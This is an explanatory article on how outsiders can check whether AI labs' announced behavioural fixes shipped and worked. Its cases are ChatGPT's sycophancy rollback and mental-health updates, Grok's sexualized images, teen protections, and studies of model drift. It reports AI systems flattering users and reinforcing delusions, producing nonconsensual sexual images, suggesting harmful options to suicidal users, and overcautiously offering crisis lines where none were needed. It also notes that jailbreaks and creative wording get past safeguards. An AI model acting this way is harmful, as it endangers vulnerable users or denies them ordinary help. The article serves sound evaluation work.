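# Checking from outside whether an AI lab's announced behavioral fix shipped and works

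## What does a lab claim when it announces a fix?

An announced fix is a public claim by an AI company, or lab, that it has changed a product already in use to reduce a particular bad behavior, such as flattery, unsafe advice, or making sexualized images of real people. Outsiders have difficulty checking this claim because the lab holds nearly everything they would need: the model, the records of real conversations and, usually, the tests. Outsiders can send prompts and read answers through a chat window or a paid connection. How much they can check this way depends largely on what exactly the lab said it had done.

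### The GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version flattered users, a behavior usually called sycophancy. CNN (2025) reported that users shared screenshots of over-the-top praise. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the model kept reassuring people even when they wrote that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

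OpenAI reversed the change in two steps. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the user's message and usually hides. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders know the wording of the Sunday edit only because someone had extracted the hidden prompt both before and after. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published the comparison, which showed that OpenAI had removed a line telling the model to "match the user's vibe" and added one telling it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the removed line, which had looked like the cause of the problem, was not, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the April update had also changed the model's weights, the learned numbers that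 determine what it writes. The change outsiders had found was therefore real and correctly dated, but it was not the rollback.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on May 2, explains that during training the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

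According to the same account, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts before release, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behavior "felt" slightly off, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, and later said this was the wrong call.

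A rollback is about the simplest fix a lab can announce, since the lab returns to a version it already knows. Even so, Steven Adler, a former testing lead at OpenAI, wondered in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the problem was really gone, and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. In a reassuring check limited to one question, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity.

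### What the 65 to 80% figure compares

Six months later, on October 27, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that its October 3 update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, had cut responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65 to 80% in conversations touching on psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI published three sets of measurements with this claim, and they do not share a baseline.

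| Topic | Fall in undesired responses in live traffic, against the August 15 version of GPT-5 | Automated score on hard test conversations, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses as clinicians judged them, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
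| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

The headline figure, a 65% fall in undesired replies, comes from live traffic. OpenAI looked for conversations with signs of distress and measured the replies against its own written guides to good and bad behavior. It did not say whether people or models judged the replies, and it gave no margin of error or starting rate. Undesired replies could have fallen from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which are very different results for someone deciding whether the product is now safe enough.

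The relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. As the company acknowledged, a detector for anything this rare will also flag many harmless conversations. Small changes in how the company measures can also change the figures a lot. To find a hundred such messages, an outsider would have to draw about a million at random from ordinary traffic, which only OpenAI has.

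The automated scores look more dramatic but deserve less weight. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025; a system card is the safety document a lab publishes with a model) explains that language models graded the answers and that the company had built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Such tests help engineers find room to improve, but they bias a before-and-after comparison toward showing improvement. If the prompts were chosen because the old model failed on them, a new model of equal quality that failed on *other* prompts would score higher. Nobody outside the company can work out how large this bias was without the prompts. Willison complained of the "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain beyond their category names.

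The scores also change when OpenAI measures again. Sixteen days after the earlier addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported new results for the same two versions. On prompts about the intent to self-harm, the August version scored 87.4% and the October version 93.3% in the first document, but both scored 89.3% in the second. The mental health gain held up (25.1% to 94.4%), and variation of this size is far too small to explain it.

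Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses. Of the three sets of graders, a skeptic would probably give theirs the most weight, although OpenAI recruited them. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which predates the GPT-5 series, so their 39 to 52% can't be used to check the 65 to 80%. Their figure may be lower because the August version was worse than GPT-4o or because the clinicians were stricter than OpenAI's own measurement, and the published numbers are consistent with either explanation.

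### One message through the system

The word "model" is a little misleading here, because users interact with a deployed system and the model is one part of it. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that a neighbor is reading their thoughts. OpenAI has described the parts of the system that message may pass through in separate posts, but not the full order in which they act.

Product settings apply before any model processes the message. A parent may have restricted a teenager's account, and the user may have picked a personality or a level of "thinking time". A lab can also change such settings by accident, as OpenAI did on January 10, 2026, when it lowered the "Extended" thinking setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It restored the setting on February 4.

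A router then decides which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, one that works at length before it replies, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the routing happens message by message and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active when they ask. This fix did not change any model. On October 3, OpenAI began sending these conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead, which it said now did as well on them as the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.6% on the hard mental health conversations in the November card. That beats the August version of Instant, but if the test is any guide, the September fix sent distressed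 people to a model that still failed on more than half of such cases. The routing also makes the 65% harder to interpret, since a different model may have answered some of the live conversations before October 3, and OpenAI did not explain how it counted those.

The chosen model receives the system prompt, then the user's message, and sometimes other text. Since May 2026, this other text can include "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things the user wrote in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model writes them. The weights then produce an answer, which may be blocked or altered by a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs.

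A lab can place a fix at any of these points, and sometimes it uses one layer to make up for a weakness in another. When GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessors on disallowed sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) pointed to system-level safeguards in ChatGPT meant to mitigate the behavior. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) come from tests on the model without such safeguards. So a published score can be accurate and still be better or worse than the behavior users see in the app.

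### Five claims in one announcement

A lab that says "We fixed it" is making at least five claims: that it deployed the change, that the change reached the people affected, that it reduced the behavior, that the reduction lasted, and that the change caused no new harm. The lab may have good evidence for one of these claims and hardly any for another.

A lab's claim that it deployed a fix is harder to check than it sounds. The natural evidence is a dated release note that names a version, together with a change in behavior that outsiders observe at about that date. Many outsiders work through the API, the programming interface through which developers send prompts to a model and get answers. There a model may appear as a snapshot, one fixed version usually with its own dated name, or under an alias, a name that the company can point at a newer snapshot at any time. In March 2025, the alias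 "chatgpt-4o-latest" began to deliver a new GPT-4o to everyone whose software used that name. Outsiders almost always have black-box access only, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights or the company's records. They can therefore observe that something changed but cannot tie the change to the version the lab tested.

Whether the fix reached the affected users is a separate question. According to the addendum, OpenAI deployed its update on October 3, but in that day's release note the update was only "starting to roll out". In August 2026 the company put new versions of two models into ChatGPT, while its coding product, Codex, kept the July versions under the same names. Checking whether a fix arrived requires tests from the kinds of ordinary accounts that the original complaints came from, whether free or paid, adult or teenage, on the phone or on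 the web.

To test the third claim, that the behavior declined, a tester needs the same prompts before and after the fix, and graders who do not know which version wrote which answer. One answer per prompt is not enough, because a language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The tester is therefore estimating how often the behavior occurs, and that estimate will vary from sample to sample.

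A test's false alarm rate is how often random variation makes it show a change when nothing has changed; by convention, researchers often accept 5%. Its statistical power is how often it detects a real change of a given size. If undesired answers truly fell from 10% to 3.5%, a standard comparison of 100 answers before the fix with 100 after would detect the fall a little less than half the time. With 300 on each side, it would do so nearly nine times in ten. An outsider who runs a small test and finds no significant improvement therefore hasn't shown that the lab's claim is false. Labs face the same problem. OpenAI warned that its own A/B measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide error bars because bad responses in sensitive conversations are so rare and the tests were relatively small.

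An announcement can't establish that a fix will last. Forty days after the October fix, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.1 Instant. On the hard mental health test, the share of failing answers rose from 5.6% under the October version to 11.7%, and for emotional reliance it rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI described both as slight regressions, which is fair on the scale of the whole test, but failures roughly doubled in the first case and nearly quadrupled in the second. Early live measurements suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT. The tests have changed too. The August 2026 card includes a warning against comparing its scores directly with those from older cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, includes a "MentalHealthBench"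 that the October 2025 documents did not have. Tracking whether a fix lasts therefore requires someone to run the same prompts, with the same grading method, on each successor model.

The claim that a fix caused no new harm is the easiest one for labs and outsiders to forget to test, because it concerns everything the fix was not about. The addendum reports that after the October update the model answered slightly fewer factual questions correctly (44% against 46%), gave false answers slightly more often (52% against 49%), and fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. The November card shows the extremism score rising from 92.2% to 97.8%, so the earlier drop was probably noise. With thirteen categories and a 5% false alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to a half if the categories are independent, so a tester has to choose in advance which side effects to look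 for. An obvious one is overcaution, such as giving crisis line numbers to people who are only having a bad week, but the addendum does not report on it. OpenAI did check everyday chats for its safety summaries in 2026, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

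## What have outside re-tests of announced fixes found?

*Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was an early before-and-after check by outsiders of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. A year earlier, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies then released new versions. When Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same photographs in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and these got 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women wrong. An industry-wide improvement is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

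A facial analysis system is easier to re-test than a chatbot. Each photograph has a right answer, and the researchers used the same API as paying customers. People who re-test chatbots have to decide what counts as a bad answer and which version of the product to test, and often nobody measured the behavior before the fix.

### Grok and the sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X announced new restrictions on January 14, 2026, to stop Grok from undressing real people.

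Whether the restrictions worked depends on how someone reaches the model. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) lists three ways to reach Grok. Users can tag the @Grok account, which replies in public, open a private Grok chat inside X, or use the separate Grok app and website, which are run by Musk's AI company, xAI. X's restrictions blocked sexualized images in Grok's public posts. X also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, but did not name those places.

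Six men and three women, all reporters in the US and the UK, tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The details here come from the Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 further prompts (67%).

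Chance alone could produce a gap this large between the two figures in samples this small, so the gap doesn't establish that a safeguard took hold. Reuters also did not say that the second batch repeated the first. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across both batches, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no response, showed a generic error or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Safeguards may have caused some of these failures, but an outsider can't tell whether the cause was a safeguard or a fault.

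Reuters had no measurement from before the announcement, so it couldn't measure how much the curbs changed the chatbot's behavior. The chatbot still produced the images most of the time. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every time when the reporters gave them identical or nearly identical prompts, which shows that a chatbot could refuse these requests. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", and neither it nor X answered detailed questions, including one about whether they had changed anything between the two batches.

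The public account had improved. Reuters found that it no longer produced sexualized images on the same scale, and the Canadian regulator cites figures from the research group AI Forensics that also show a drop. Over half of more than 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 contained people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10%. This is the best evidence of a reduction in the Grok case, but most of the drop had happened by the day X made its announcement. Horvath reported for NBC News that X had also limited the public image feature to paying customers, which could have changed what people asked for even if the safeguards had no effect.

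Other journalists also found that the fix worked in some parts of Grok but not others. Horvath reported that the separate app, the website and the Grok tab inside X would all still remove clothing from photos of people who had not consented. LBC reported that when Guardian reporters asked Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, to put real women in bikinis, it made short videos of the women undressing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) added that the safeguards stopped some obvious requests but users could get around them with creative wording.

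The later findings are evidence about whether the problem continued, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurred. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of AI-generated sexualized images of real women posted to X over the previous month. That count isn't comparable with the 1.8 million figure, because it includes only images that reporters came across, while 1.8 million is an estimate for the whole platform. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered a June investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Old images can stay online after a company stops making new ones, so this is weaker evidence about the generator than about xAI's moderation.

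The Canadian regulator concluded in June that X and xAI had deployed several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. xAI had told the regulator that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made with its separate app and website. If so, xAI could not tell how far the number had fallen there, where reporters kept getting the images. xAI refused to suspend Grok Imagine but agreed to submit quarterly reports and independent audits of its safeguards, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

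### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

Two outside tests of OpenAI's models seem to contradict each other. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o. A Princeton-led team later reported that GPT-5 behaved much better.

CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's, Landymore reported in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. For example, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note addressed to the user's parents, while GPT-4o refused. The difference of 11 answers could be due to chance. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. That difference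 is far too large to be chance. How much harm this encouragement does depends on what the model offers to do next.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect its improvements of early October, which would place the tests between GPT-5's launch in August and the October 3 update. If so, the study tested OpenAI's August claim that GPT-5 was safer. It would not show whether the October fix worked, though its results would be a useful baseline for anyone who reran the same 120 prompts. OpenAI also said that CCDH had used the API, which it said has fewer safeguards than the chat product. The use of the API was easy to miss. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) described the results as applying to GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT".

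The Princeton-led study *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to how people use chatbots. It covers 56 conversations of 20 turns each, started from 14 opening messages in SpiralBench, an existing test of how chatbots handle delusional users. In one message, the user believes that snippets of overheard conversation are answering their thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusion. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, giving each model every opening message once through the API and once through the ChatGPT website. On the website, research assistants pasted in each message by hand from new paid accounts.

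Two assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviors and four good ones. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark the same behavior more than once in a reply. The scores below are the average total per reply.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
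| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o. The scores are rough because each column has only 14 conversations, but the gap of more than 5 points is large compared with their standard errors (1.33 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-5). The grading is a bigger concern than the sample size. The two assistants' scores for harmful advice were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09), so the totals are more reliable than the scores for individual behaviors. Whoever pasted in the messages also graded the replies, knowing which model had written them. GPT-5 graded the conversations too and its scores showed the same overall pattern, which helps a little, although it was partly grading itself.

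Sycophancy fell by only about half. GPT-5 still scored an average of 0.78 per turn, which means that at most 78% of its replies contained any sycophancy, and probably fewer, because a single strong instance counts as 3. Kirgis and colleagues' description of "nearly one" sycophantic behavior per turn therefore seems somewhat too high. That is still a lot for a model whose maker had promised, after the April rollback, to deal with the problem. GPT-5 also pushed back against the user only slightly more than GPT-4o did (0.44 versus 0.31).

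The two studies could both be right, because a model can become less willing to endorse a delusion and more willing to write a fictional suicide note. CCDH mostly asked for things a model should refuse to provide, while the simulated user in the Princeton-led study mainly wanted agreement. CCDH blamed the worse results on OpenAI's decision to move GPT-5 away from outright refusals toward what OpenAI calls safe completions, in which the model gives the most helpful answer it can within safety limits.

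Conversation length also matters. On the website, GPT-4o referred users to help most often around the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so less often at first and most often near the end. The two models reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to a similar degree in the first few turns, and then GPT-4o got much worse. A test that stops after one answer, as CCDH's appears to have done, measures GPT-4o near its best and misses most of GPT-5's advantage.

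These results give some support to OpenAI's objection to testing through the API. GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than on the website, where it was 40 times as likely to refer the user to help. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. If CCDH's prompts followed the same pattern, testing on the website would have improved GPT-4o's result more than GPT-5's. But CCDH used very different prompts and tested GPT-5 earlier.

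ChatGPT's router also makes the website figures for GPT-4o harder to interpret. If it redirected sensitive messages during Kirgis and colleagues' website tests, a newer model wrote some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o, and the real gap between the two models is larger than the table shows. They note that there is no evidence that the router is active in the API.

### What changed between August and October

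Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with SpiralBench's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-4o scored about the same both times. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

They rightly present this as a warning that a model can change under a fixed name. Both runs used "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI says points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. But their timeline of OpenAI's releases omits the October 3 update, which OpenAI designed to improve this kind of conversation and which very probably came between the two runs. The reversal may therefore be the best outside evidence that the October fix shipped and made a large difference, even though nobody set out to test it. This evidence is persuasive because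 GPT-4o's scores stayed steady. If the simulated user or the grading had changed in those two months, those scores should have moved too.

This evidence remains circumstantial. Kirgis and colleagues give no exact date for the October run, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm which version answered on either occasion. They measured a tenfold change in the balance of good and bad behavior, while OpenAI reported a 65 to 80% reduction in undesired responses. Because these are different measures, the test supports the direction of OpenAI's claim but doesn't check the size of the reduction.

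People who tested the product without a baseline got less favorable results. In The Guardian's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, the updated GPT-5 answered some suicidal prompts with crisis lines and sympathy, but in other answers it suggested tall buildings open to the public after the user had mentioned losing a job. UK psychologists who posed as patients found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions and missed signs of crisis, according to OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (November 2025). Neither result contradicts a 65% reduction, since a product can fail much less often than before and still give answers that could get someone killed.

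### Protections for teenagers

The most thorough before-and-after test of a chatbot's safety features covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. It combines settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised stronger protections, wider alerts to parents and less talk that makes the chatbot sound like a friend.

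Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, had already reviewed OpenAI's earlier protections. In October 2025, after the company introduced parental controls, Common Sense Media (2025) found better guardrails but still rated ChatGPT "High Risk". A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT and its main rivals had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still missed other mental health conditions. The assessments were separate and their methods changed, so they can't be used to measure a trend.

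The 2026 test was better designed. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran about 2,000 prompts between July 13 and August 17. After confirming that the new mode was active, they repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts between August 25 and September 28. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for crisis help. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent, ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts as follows.

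| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Replies on some topics changed much more than the overall figures. The share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering at least one of the three resources stayed at 88%. Before the launch, almost every ChatGPT reply to these prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did.

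Counting hotline referrals is a crude way to judge a conversation with a distressed teenager. The clinicians who read the replies thought much of the content was sound, and in some areas better than before. On eating disorders, for instance, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie target or help a girl hide her behavior from her mother. It also offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD that did not need them, and such overcaution can lead teenagers to ignore the referrals.

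The test shows fairly well what a teenager would have got in July and in September, but it is much weaker evidence that the new mode caused the difference. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change in the underlying model between the two periods would look the same in its results. Such a change may explain the difference, since OpenAI put new versions of two models into ChatGPT that August. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a drop there too would have pointed to the model.

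Some of the promised changes made no visible difference. OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT should not "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". Testers ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on accounts registered as 13 and 17, and most answers were functionally identical before and after the launch. When told that friends were worried about how much the teenager talked to it, ChatGPT replied in both periods, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably refused outright requests for romantic and sexual roleplay, as it already had in July.

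A feature can also ship without having the intended effect. ChatGPT's new homework reminders, which suggest a tutoring mode to students who seem to want a shortcut, appeared in 91% of the relevant tests. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 tests where a reminder appeared, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch.

The most disputed finding concerns alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Two older accounts that had already received hundreds of test prompts produced four alerts in total. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of a single conversation.

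OpenAI answered that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to say so. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation, but it does not say how many accounts were in each group, and four alerts are very little evidence of how a hidden system works. OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on August 18 but did not launch them until September 10, so a test between those dates could not have shown whether they worked.

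Teenagers who register as adults may not get any of these protections. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate a user's age from how they use it, so testers spent seven days writing as young teenagers from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a ride from a parent. ChatGPT sometimes correctly stated that the user was 13, but it never switched an account to the teen mode. OpenAI's system also considers account age and usage patterns, so it might eventually have identified these users as teenagers.

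## How much do deployed models change without notice?

Common Sense Media could not tell whether the teen mode or a new underlying model had changed ChatGPT's replies between July and September. Any before-and-after test of a fix has this weakness, because a deployed system also changes for reasons unrelated to the fix. Researchers use "drift" to mean change over time in the behavior of a service that keeps the same name. Some drift comes from silent updates, which materially change behavior but which the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. A tester who knows the usual size of drift can judge how much of an apparent improvement might have happened without the fix.

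### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on math problems, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles. In the math test, the researchers asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. OpenAI offered both versions side by side as dated snapshots, so the study measured the size of one update rather than detecting a change made under a fixed model name.

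Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the paper seemed to prove them right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in its test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that never does scores zero, whether or not either can do the math. When they ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

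Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test in a revised version of the paper, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure supports the critics, since a model that calls nearly every number composite would get about half of the answers right. The March figure fits their account less well, because a model that always guessed "prime" would also have scored about 50%.

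The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit would not help. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than nine in ten composites have a factor that small. The March version could apparently reject many of these easy cases when it wrote out its steps, since it scored only 59.6% when it was not instructed to do so. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its answers averaged four characters, compared with more than 600 in March.

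This dispute depends on the difference between a capability, which is what a model can do under some prompt, and a behavior, which is what it does under a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that models get most of their capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training. Labs then shape behavior with fine-tuning, a cheaper form of further training that they repeat regularly. An update can therefore change behavior greatly while capability stays about the same. The revised paper's other GPT-4 results include a clear example.

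| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Code accepted as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing text around it (same problems) | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered when asked with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion survey questions answered (1,506 questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam, correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

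Between March and June, GPT-4 started putting formatting marks around its code. The automatic checker rejected code with these marks, which made GPT-4 seem much worse at programming. With the marks removed, the June version's code passed more often than the March version's.

Most announced fixes are also changes in behavior, and the model may still have the capability it no longer shows. In June, GPT-4 answered only 5 of the 100 sensitive questions when asked plainly, but it answered 31 when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

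Many of a model's answers can also change while its average score changes little. GPT-4's exam score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. After a fix, a model can fail at the same overall rate as before but on different prompts.

### Following a service for weeks or months

Two measurements three months apart can't show when a change happened or whether it was sudden. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models nearly every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Election news could also change the answers, so they included control questions that events should not affect, such as the date of the election or a candidate's voting record before 2024. If the answers to those changed,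 the system itself had probably changed.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some of these coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions. To compare open-ended answers, they converted each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between lists. That distance can show that answers changed but not whether they got better or worse, so a tester checking a fix would also need to grade them.

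In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked only refusals. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, their system, AI Watchman, prompted models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, GPT-5 1.2%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, and took this as confirmation of OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refuses less often than its earlier models. The drop is real, but almost all of it came from a fall in refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, the two models refused at almost the same rate, roughly 1.2% and 1.1%, so the drop is little evidence of how the models treat sensitive subjects. The count also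 omits cases in which a model agreed to repeat a page and then shortened or altered it.

AI Watchman also recorded sudden increases in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise came from four pages or fewer. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% in the first week of September because of two pages, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later.

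The system sends each page only once per round, so the researchers checked the abortion result by running a few pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though the regular rounds had recorded no refusals of that page. These reruns show fairly well how GPT-4.1 behaved in September, but nobody had run the pages 100 times in August, so the evidence of a *change* still comes from single answers. Dai and colleagues concluded only that refusals had "likely" increased.

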